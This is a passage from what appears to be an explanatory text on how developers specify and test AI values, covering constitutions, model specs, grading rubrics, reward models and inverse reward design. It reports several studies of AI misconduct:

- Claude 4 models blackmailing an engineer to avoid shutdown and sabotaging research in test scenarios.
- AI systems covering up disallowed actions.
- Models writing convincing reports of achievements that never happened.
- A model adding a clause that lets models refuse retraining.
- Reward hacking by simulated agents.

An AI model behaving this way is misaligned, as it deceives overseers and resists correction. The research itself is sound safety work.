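The third row would have exposed the problem with the laptop. Laptops are in the list of things that varied, but nothing in the list of things owners cared about relates to them. A reviewer who compares the two lists can ask whether future owners will be equally unconcerned about their laptops, and the designer can add owners who do care before deploying the robot in kitchens.

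## Specifying the values of a language model

A chatbot's developer makes the same three choices as the coffee robot's designer, on a much larger scale. The proxy task is pretraining, or next-word prediction. Written principles and the grading criteria that apply them specify what matters, much as a feature set does for a robot. The prompts and training environments make up the task distribution. An environment is a simulated job, such as fixing a program or answering a customer's emails, in which the model acts and a program or another model scores the result.

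The requirement that a chatbot be honest about what it doesn't know affects all three choices. Suppose a user describes a rash that fits several conditions and asks what it is.

### What predicting text supplies

Pretraining gives the network a concept of doubt without anyone having to define it. People continue a sentence differently after "I'm fairly sure" than after "I have no idea", so a network that ignored the difference would predict badly. The image network in the earlier example could leave out a coffee spill with almost no increase in error, because the spill took up so little of the image. Remarks about what people know, want and regret make up a far larger share of the training text.

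The text also contains expectations that a developer would rather not pass on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown in fictional test scenarios. They mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while the scenarios had the model read emails and use tools on its own. They think that the model, lacking guidance, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in science fiction often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, although the rate was still high when the AI was called Claude.

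### What the companies write down

For years, developers specified a language model's values mostly through people's comparisons of its outputs. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They decided to check for definitions only after a first pass turned up so few. Their sample ends in 2024, so it mostly predates the long documents that companies now publish to specify their models' values.

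Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. Anthropic replaced it on 22 January 2026 with a document of more than 20,000 words that gives reasons as well as instructions (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a similar document for its models, in May 2024 and has revised it several times. The Verge reported that the February 2025 version was 63 pages long, up from about 10.

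These documents are long for a person to write, but they contain little information by the measure of Marklund and colleagues. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so 20,000 words contain about 120,000 bits. That is about a twentieth of the 2.33 million bits in the least demanding of the earlier examples. If their bound applied here, pretraining and the rest of the training would have to supply nearly all the required information.

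The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. A rule against ever naming a diagnosis would be easy to check but often unhelpful. A standard such as matching confidence to evidence covers diagnosis and many cases that nobody listed, but someone has to decide how it applies each time. Much of the work of specifying values therefore moves from the constitution's writers to the people and models that produce the grading criteria and examples, much as a court fills gaps in a contract.

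Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, according to a note in the document, and the aim is for all other guidance and training to be consistent with it. Amanda Askell, its lead author, told Lawfare that one benefit is that when a model behaves badly, outsiders can compare the behaviour with the document to tell whether the company intended it or the training went wrong.

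The comparison is less informative if other guidance departs from the document, and outsiders see little of that guidance. About 15 AI safety staff and fellows discussed the constitution the evening after it came out. The first recommendation in *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* was that Anthropic be more open about how it trains Claude's character. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and says too little about where the power to shape the model lies.

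### From a principle to a score

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing as much confidence as it has grounds for. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rough ranking of five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A ranking is not enough for training by reward, which needs numbers. Suppose a grader gives the five outcomes 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the model's best guess about the rash is right with probability p. The expected scores are:

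Confident answer: p

Hedged answer: 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

No answer: 0.5

The model maximizes its expected score by declining when p, the probability that its answer is right, is below 40%, hedging between 40% and 60%, and answering confidently above that. If the grader lowers the score for a confident wrong answer from 0 to −4, the expected score of a confident answer becomes 5p − 4, and the model should answer confidently only when p is above about 96%. Under the original scores, it could confidently state a diagnosis that has a nearly 40% chance of being wrong. Both sets of scores follow the written ranking, so whoever picks the numbers decides what counts as honesty about uncertainty. A simpler scheme that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else makes guessing better than admitting ignorance, however small p is.

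Open-ended answers need more detailed criteria. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician. These criteria cover only health. If each took five minutes to write, one doctor would need about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, to write them all.

Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model judges which ones an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive points. For the rash, doctors might write these:

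| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the description fits several conditions | +8 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| States one diagnosis as certain | −6 |

An answer that meets the first three criteria and avoids the fourth scores 15/15, or 1. An answer that declares that the rash is ringworm, but lists the warning signs in plain language, scores (5 + 2 − 6)/15, or 0.07. If it also includes a stock sentence about other possible conditions, a lenient grader may award the 8 points for the first criterion, raising the score to 0.6. A model trained on such grades could learn to add the sentence without becoming less certain in the rest of the answer.

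### Prompts and example answers

The choice of prompts can undo a careful grading scheme. If the model has at least a 70% chance of answering every training question correctly, confident answers are always best under the first set of scores. A model that never hedges then gets the same reward as one that would hedge on harder questions, so training does not favour the honest model. Tang and colleagues proved the same kind of result for answer formats missing from training. Someone therefore has to include questions that the model probably can't answer, and decide how many.

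Developers also train models on example answers, which other models now often write. Kutasov and colleagues produced some of their examples by adding an instruction to a model's prompt, collecting its answers, and deleting the instruction before training, so that the new model would learn to follow the instruction without being given it. One instruction they tried was to acknowledge uncertainty and the limits of the model's knowledge and judgement.

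A randomly chosen transcript from another of their datasets shows the kind of judgement involved. A security architect for a power grid asks how much capacity automated defences should be able to cut without human approval. Claude suggests a tiered scheme but declines to recommend a figure, on the grounds that it lacks knowledge of the grid and that the operators should decide. Some readers would call this answer honest and others would call it unhelpful. A model trained on thousands of such answers learns the preference of whoever set the standard for them.

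For the requirement to be honest about uncertainty, the human decisions are these:

| Stage | Who does most of the work | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Millions of writers | Which text to include |
| Written principle | Company staff | How to rank candour against usefulness |
| Grading criteria | Staff, outside experts | How much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one |
| Prompts and environments | Staff, contractors, models | How often the model should meet questions it can't answer |
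| Example answers | Models following staff instructions | What good hedging sounds like, and when to decline |
| Final tests | Staff, outside testers | How much false confidence is acceptable |

### Paying for the work, or delegating it

Environments are a large part of the cost. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them over the following year. Most environments teach skills like programming, but designing each one also requires deciding what counts as success. If a coding environment rewards a model for passing tests and doesn't score its report on the work, the reward doesn't discourage the model from overstating what it did.

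Models now do much of the writing. To teach Claude its constitution, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divide these into several thousand subtypes, and write documents for each. The documents total more than 300 million tokens, or about 225 million words, which would take a person writing 1,000 words an hour over a century of full-time work.

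The researchers still had to supply the constitution, a description of what they wanted and many corrections. They complained that the invented users introduced themselves by name, gave too much background and organised their messages too well. They also banned a list of overused names, including Chen, Johnson and Sarah. Writing these notes is also specification work, though far less than writing the documents.

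In a more recent experiment, AI agents also designed the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, to reduce one at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method with training data, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on public benchmarks for safety. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help.

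The agents reduced the work of finding a remedy, but the people who built the benchmarks had already specified the fault. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks for this reason. If no benchmark measured a form of deception, the agents would have no score to improve.

A model that writes training data can also change the specification. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes a researcher asking Claude Opus 5.5 for documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it saw, although the same technique worked for other unintuitive beliefs. The researcher found the clause only after asking why the experiment had failed. This is one person's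 account of one project, and the clause may not have caused the failure, but a single sentence in a prompt can end up in thousands of documents.

### Looking for gaps and conflicts in the documents

A written document has an advantage over a set of comparisons because people can search it for contradictions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and putting them to 12 models from four companies. A mild example would be a frightened user's request for reassurance about a rash, where kindness and candour favour different answers.

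In more than 70,000 cases, the models' answers differed significantly. Models from different companies may differ because the companies want different things, so the comparison among OpenAI's models is more informative. Requests on which those models strongly disagreed were 5 to 13 times as likely to produce frequent breaches of the Model Spec. The researchers found that some principles contradicted each other and others could be read in several ways. The models they used to judge compliance agreed with one another only moderately, which also suggests that the wording is open to interpretation.

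The method finds places where a document fails to settle a conflict between values that the researchers thought to include. If all the models share a blind spot, they agree and the method misses it. Human readers can find other problems. The reviewers in *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* wanted Anthropic to close some edge cases and to consider whether other AI models might have moral status. They discussed the document for one evening rather than testing it systematically, and they thought it was good overall.

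### Training that carried over, and training that did not

Even a document without gaps would have to change the model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues provide the most detailed public evidence on how to achieve that. They used three fictional scenarios in which a model could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

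They first trained the model on scenarios of the same kind, with answers in which it behaved well. Then they tried answers that also discussed the model's values, and finally a very different dataset of ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
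| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the 10,000 transcripts behind the second row made little difference, although they all showed a model resisting temptations much like those in the test. Adding reasons had a much larger effect. The chats with advice worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios while using about 1/28 as much data, even though the model in the chats used no tools and faced no temptation itself.

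Training on the similar scenarios mainly improved results on the matching test. It did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, where the advice data gave the best overall result. Anthropic had used the similar scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it hides a fault without removing it.

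Most of the advice data's effect depended on having Claude review its first answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit better. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting point. Without an earlier step in which Claude improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error.

A second set of experiments used documents instead of conversations. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on a small amount of generic chat. Training on a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates are for one scenario and a different starting model, so they can't be compared directly with the table. None of the stories was written to target the test scenarios, and many were about ordinary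 difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The model learned less about the constitution from the same facts when the researchers rewrote them as questions and answers. A model trained on the documents also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, so it had not fully taken on the character it could describe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

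The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The documents still helped, and combining them with reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. To test the task distribution separately, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat environments with harmful requests. The tools were useless for the requests, but the models improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios. Variety in an apparently irrelevant part of the prompt helped, as it did with Tang and colleagues' instruction templates.

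These results come from one company's mid-sized and small models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't know exactly why the documents or stories work, and don't expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward. Anthropic also made other changes between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the newer model's perfect score on the scenarios isn't evidence for any single method.

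OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from training a model on documents about AIs between pretraining and the later stages. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, showing good rather than bad AIs in the documents made no substantial difference. The two companies used different documents and models, so each result may hold only for its own set-up. OpenAI calls its results early and says other versions of this training might work better.

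In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who is on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

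The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported that the obvious one generalised badly, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. But a developer can't tell from a dataset's content alone whether it will generalise well, since the advice data looked less relevant than the similar scenarios but worked better. The developer has to test the model in situations unlike its training, and someone must think of those situations.

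### Understanding a value and acting on it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was early to warn about advanced AI, long stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that captures human values. Language models can explain honesty, recognise it and write examples of it. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people, and a program could query it for those judgements. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that specifying human values had therefore turned out easier than expected, and that this should change people's view of the whole alignment problem. He did not claim that a model would be motivated to act on its judgements.

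Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others associated with MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. A judge that does well on ordinary cases may still fail on the strange ones that a powerful system finds when it searches for a high score. Part of the disagreement was about what MIRI's researchers had meant years earlier, and experiments on current models can't settle that.

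*Teaching Claude Why* contains evidence for both sides. In the blackmail scenario, models often recognised what they were doing. One noted that using an engineer's affair as leverage might count as blackmail, then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. This supports the reply to Barnett, since the model understood the value and still acted against it.

However, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write and correct the advice data, the same model that misbehaved in 22% of runs. It understood the constitution well enough to produce training data that almost eliminated the misbehaviour. Nobody had to write thousands of example answers or define blackmail. Barnett's point holds here, because the model's understanding greatly reduced the work of specification.

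Developers cannot always rely on that understanding. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training answers with the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to predict people's judgements. This worked less well than selecting them with a simple check for misbehaviour, probably because neither the preference model nor Claude could reliably identify proper behaviour in this unfamiliar setting.

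Judges can also be misled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models give reasonable critical reviews of work in fairly straightforward cases, but also produce write-ups that convince reviewers of achievements that never happened. This occasionally works even when the reviewer is told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The essay draws on its author's experience, not a controlled study. A model that can spot an overstated report may still write one, and a reviewing model that accepts the report would reward the overstatement in training.

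### Specifications that people keep revising

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a constitution, is enough for robust alignment. The argument, first published in 2025, combines three old philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale, so no set of weights between them is correct. And a widely used AI system changes the world in ways that change what the words in its specification mean. For example, "transparency" once meant giving a clear explanation. Once a system can give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, the word can mean either giving a clear explanation or giving an accurate one.

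According to Spizzirri, the usual remedies undermine one another. Richer data on people's choices would help with the first problem, but those data contain the conflicts between values that make up the second. A developer can keep several values separate instead of weighting them, but the system must still pick one action, and the meanings of the values may change in the meantime. Newer data would help with changing meanings, but people answer in the old vocabulary. Spizzirri says this doesn't prove that every possible remedy fails. The trap applies only to a closed specification, one that has stopped changing in response to the system it governs, and such a specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

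By that standard, the companies' documents are at least partly open. Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution, and OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec. Anthropic also changed its training data after finding blackmail in tests of Claude 4. Spizzirri's main evidence that the trap is already a practical problem is a study by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which found blackmail and similar behaviour in models from several companies. Spizzirri argues that better data alone won't remove such weaknesses, but it removed most of the blackmail that the tests could measure. This case fits Spizzirri's argument about revision better than the one about deep limits.

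People also have to choose between incommensurable values, so the point about them is weaker than it looks. A doctor with a frightened patient has no common scale for weighing candour against comfort, and doctors often choose well. A developer that writes a document giving reasons and leaves the choice to judgement, as Anthropic does, accepts that no formula will settle it in advance.

Changing meanings are a more serious difficulty for a revised document. If chatbots say "I may be wrong" in every answer, users stop noticing it, and a model can satisfy an old criterion for honesty about uncertainty while telling people nothing. The developer could rewrite the criterion to reward saying which part of an answer is doubtful and why, but only after somebody had noticed the change. People are not stuck with their old vocabulary, since Spizzirri could describe the split in "transparency" in ordinary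 words, but they need to notice such changes and revise the document quickly enough.

Revising the document also doesn't change a model already in use, which keeps what it learned from the older version unless the company trains it further. Earlier versions also persist through training data. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls the document a perpetual work in progress and points out that discussion of it will spread through the text used to train later models, including those of other companies. The essay asks Anthropic to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and to say so publicly if it overrules either.

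## Testing the specification and correcting it in use

Someone has to find the errors in a specification, whether it is a list of three features or a 20,000-word constitution. The easiest test is to hold back some of the human feedback, train on the rest, and count how often the learned reward is higher for the option that people preferred in the held-back data. Developers routinely use this test, but it can miss the most damaging errors.

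### Why accuracy on held-out feedback is not enough

The simulated arm that learned to spin instead of reaching for its target had a reward model that passed this test easily. Tien and colleagues saw the same pattern in their feeding and scratching tasks, even when the reward model received all the information it needed:

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
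|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the other two tasks, as with the arm, the learned reward scored the robot's bad behaviour above the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. The arm's reward model correctly scored folding up below reaching the target, and went wrong only when the arm also spun. Held-out comparisons miss such errors because optimisation leads the robot into situations they don't cover. In tests with noisy choices, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

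Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a low average error on the feedback data does not rule out such failures, which they measure by regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Suppose a bad policy only visits situations that make up less than a fraction ε of the feedback data. A reward model can give those situations the top score, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε times the reward's range. A system that maximises this learned reward will follow the bad policy.

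For example, suppose the mug is above the laptop in one of every 1,000 moments in the coffee robot's data. A reward model that is wrong only about those moments has an average error of at most 0.1% of the reward range. Yet a robot that maximises the model's predicted reward could hold every mug above the laptop.

The same paper also shows that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every situation in a fixed environment. But the less often the rarest situation appears in the data, the lower the error must be, so in a kitchen with billions of possible situations, nobody could confirm that it was low enough. Developers of language models often penalise a system for moving away from a reference policy, but this does not remove the problem in general.

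Fluri and colleagues show that a dangerous reward model can pass the test, but not that training will produce one. The damage also depends on how long the system optimises. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified language model that learns by raising the probability of answers with high rewards. They proved that wrong scores for answers the model almost never gives have a negligible effect at first. However, the proof treats these answers as harmless only below a threshold probability, which shrinks exponentially as training goes on. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a little optimisation of a flawed reward can help.

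Some errors would remain even with unlimited feedback. People often approve of a step because of what it leads to, while the learning method treats their approval as a reward for the step itself. Someone might like to see the robot waiting at the coffee machine because coffee comes next, but a robot that is rewarded just for waiting will stay there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the resulting errors can be severe. In its example, the reward that best fits the feedback leads to a policy with an average true reward of −1, although another policy would achieve a positive average.

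### What accuracy does predict

A reward model's accuracy has some predictive value. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce language models with less regret, though the relationship was weaker when the test prompts differed from those in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder benchmark for reward models, reports that its scores correlate highly with later performance.

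Shang and colleagues found a much weaker connection. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also tried a modified accuracy score that ignores a wrong ranking if the inferior answer scores below the language model's average, because training is unlikely to reinforce such an answer. The modified score usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, so the choice of test questions does not explain the disagreement.

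An inaccurate reward can even help. Shang and colleagues proved that a model can get stuck on mediocre answers if it already gives them much more often than excellent ones. A reward that scores the mediocre answers too low avoids this. In one experiment, a model had to satisfy two constraints, one of which was much easier at the start. If it got half a point for each, it could end up learning only the easy one, but it could learn both if only fully correct answers were rewarded. Someone designing a partial-credit scheme therefore has to consider what the model can already do as well as what a good answer looks like.

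*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes training language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, while others chose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size tested, but in seven of eight matched settings, the story-writing models reached a higher peak quality when trained with the judges that chose immediately.

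One reasoning judge had an accuracy of 83%. Its writer peaked at 803 on a scale like chess ratings, then fell to 501 by the end of the main experiment. Before its special training, the same judge had an accuracy of only 60%, yet its writer finished the main experiment at 542. A single score, taken at the peak or at the end, would not have shown that the first writer's rating rose and then fell.

These ratings came from a larger model that agreed with readers' votes on human-written stories 79% of the time. It gave immediate verdicts, which may have favoured judges that did the same. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results. The experiment is still good evidence that developers should choose a reward model by how well the models trained with it perform,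 and keep checking as training continues.

### How many tests a rare case takes

Suppose a case comes up with frequency p. The chance of missing it in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

A designer needs about 300,000 random trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least once a case that comes up once in 100,000 trips. At five seconds per trip, a person would need about 417 hours to judge them all, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. To have the same chance of seeing the case at least ten times, the designer needs about 1.6 million trips.

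A reward model that is wrong only about such a rare case is still right 99.999% of the time, so the error barely lowers held-out accuracy. A random test set of 1,770 comparisons, the size Tien and colleagues used, would have less than a 2% chance of including the case at all.

Yet if 10,000 households each use the robot ten times a day, the case comes up about once a day. There may also be many such cases. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 trips, about one trip in 100 would involve one of them, and 300,000 random tests would still miss about 50 kinds. Nayebi proved a related result, that finite samples cover rare high-loss states poorly when the range of situations is large enough.

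A designer who suspects that laptops are a problem needs far fewer tests. If one test in ten has an open laptop on the shortest route, about 30 tests give a 95% chance of including one, a 10,000-fold reduction. The failure rate in these tests no longer matches the rate in use, so the designer has to weight the results by how often the case occurs in use. The size of the loss from a failure also matters. A one-in-100,000 chance of ruining a $1,500 laptop costs 1.5 cents per trip on average, as much as a 15-cent nuisance on every tenth trip.

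The saving depends on someone naming the case, but a general recipe can reduce this work by generating cases that nobody has named individually. *CriticHack* (2026) tested reward models for robots on tasks such as opening a drawer. The reward from one model, Robometer, depended on the task but not on which object the instruction named, so a robot could learn to act on the wrong one. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the robot's success rate revealed this. The paper recommends adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene and measuring outcomes independently of the reward. Its evidence comes mostly from two simulated tasks with a few training runs each. An engineer could apply the recipe to every object in a kitchen without knowing which ones owners care about, but the recipe would not reveal a preference about routes.

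Failures are also scarce in many collections of robot data. *Position* (2026), which argues that good reward models need examples of bad behaviour, tested three leading robot reward models on videos of real failures. In one video, all three models' scores kept rising while the robot was failing. On tasks involving tools, the models picked the better of two motions only 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

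### Letting the system find its own loopholes

Optimisation drives a system towards errors in its reward, so its behaviour can show people where to look. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this to correct a reward that someone has already written:

1. The system trains on the written reward.
2. A person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations.
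3. A network learns a correction to add to the written reward. Training discourages changes where the reward already agrees with the person. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the score of the behaviour that the person rejected.
4. The system trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

In one of four simulated tests, the written reward was the average speed of traffic. The automated cars learned to block a slip road so that other cars could not join the motorway. Comparisons with ordinary driving expose this quickly, because the automated cars block the slip road all the time. In the other tests, the system set lockdown rules, gave insulin and watered tomatoes.

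By the end of all four tests, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed far fewer comparisons. It did so even when the reference policy started out random. However, a program using the true reward, rather than a person, answered the comparisons. In the insulin test, training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse.

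Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that once the system's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake, judges behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible, and compares every relevant pair of trajectories. The comparisons in their experiments did not meet these conditions.

This method reduces the designer's work because nobody has to predict the loophole. But it can reveal only errors that appear in the training environments, so it would miss the danger to laptops if no training home had a laptop.

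### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also take account of which environments its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly while keeping off the grass. Alice tests the reward on maps with dirt and grass, and does not think of lava. Standard methods treat the weight on lava as a fact about what Alice wants, even if it is zero or arbitrary. Inverse reward design treats the whole reward as evidence, and assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they considered. In symbols:

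P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote, w* for the true weights, and M̃ for the environment the designer considered. φ̃ stands for the feature totals the robot would get in M̃ by following the written reward, and β for how good the designer is at writing rewards. This is the noisily rational model again, with the designer choosing among rewards instead of routes.

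Suppose Alice's map has a dirt route of length 6 and a route of length 4 that crosses four cells of grass. Each unit of length lowers the true reward by 1, β is 1, and the robot considers only two kinds of written reward, one leading to each route. Alice writes a reward that leads to the dirt route. If grass truly carries a penalty of 2 per cell, the dirt and grass routes are worth −6 and −12, and the chance that Alice would write such a reward is 99.8%. If grass carries no penalty, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the chance is 12%. The written reward is therefore strong evidence that Alice dislikes grass. Neither route touches lava, so Alice would be equally likely to write this reward whatever lava is worth, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

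In a new place, a route of length 4 crosses two lava cells, and a detour has length 7. Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely.

| Weight on lava | Lava route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −7 |
| 0, as Alice wrote | −4 | −7 |
| +10 | 16 | −7 |
| Average | −4 | −7 |
| Worst case | −24 | −7 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the average over the possible rewards also crosses it, because the extreme possibilities cancel out. The robot therefore needs a rule for acting cautiously as well as an estimate of its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the option with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

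The cautious rule's choice depends on the reference point the robot measures rewards against. If the robot scores both routes relative to the lava route, the lava route gets 0 whatever lava is worth, while the detour gets anything from −23 to 17, so the rule sends the robot over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. Somebody has to choose the reference point too, and the researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

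They tested the method on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the cells. With a simple indicator for each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell instead of a lava indicator. It still avoided lava well if the written reward used these measurements directly. All the methods did worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could easily mistake lava for a target. The designer was a program, so these tests do not show how well the model describes the mistakes that real engineers make.

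Judging how strongly a written reward supports some true reward takes a lot of computation, because the robot must compare the written reward with all the others the designer could have written and work out how it would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled some of these alternatives, or treated the written reward as a set of demonstrations in the training environment. Both methods still require the robot to solve planning problems, which is manageable on a small grid but very demanding in a large environment.

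The possible rewards must also include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features, and point out that no weighted sum of red, green and blue values is likely to describe the value of terrain. A coffee robot whose sensors do not register laptops cannot become uncertain about them. The method also makes a robot cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava if both were new to it.

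The designer no longer has to name every hazard, but someone may have to tell the robot which unfamiliar things are safe. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions in which the designer chooses among candidate rewards. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) continues the questions after deployment. The system collects environments it encounters in use and asks which candidate reward works best in each, acting cautiously in the meantime. Like the targeted questions to users described earlier, these focus on what the system is uncertain about. In simulated 12-by-12 grids, the method learned the reward faster than earlier versions and adapted quickly to new features. Whoever answers the questions takes over part of the designer's specification work.

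### Correcting the system only when it surprises someone

Answering questions takes time even when the system would have done the right thing. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person gives a machine one task after another and steps in only after a mistake. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parking the car. There is also an unknown reward, covering things like courtesy to other drivers, that stays the same across tasks. The machine proposes what to do, and if its proposal is worse than the best option by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour.

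Suppose the coffee robot knows that the weight on path length is −1 and that the weight on exposure is between 0 and −10. It acts on the midpoint, −5. In its first kitchen, the detour around the laptop adds 3 units to the route, so the robot takes it. The owner, whose true weight is −2, thinks this route is too long and shows the robot the direct one. The weight must then be between 0 and −3, so the robot uses the new midpoint, −1.5. In the next kitchen, the detour adds 1.8 units. The robot goes over the laptop, and the owner corrects it again. The weight must now be between −1.8 and −3, so two corrections have reduced the width of the range from 10 to 1.2.

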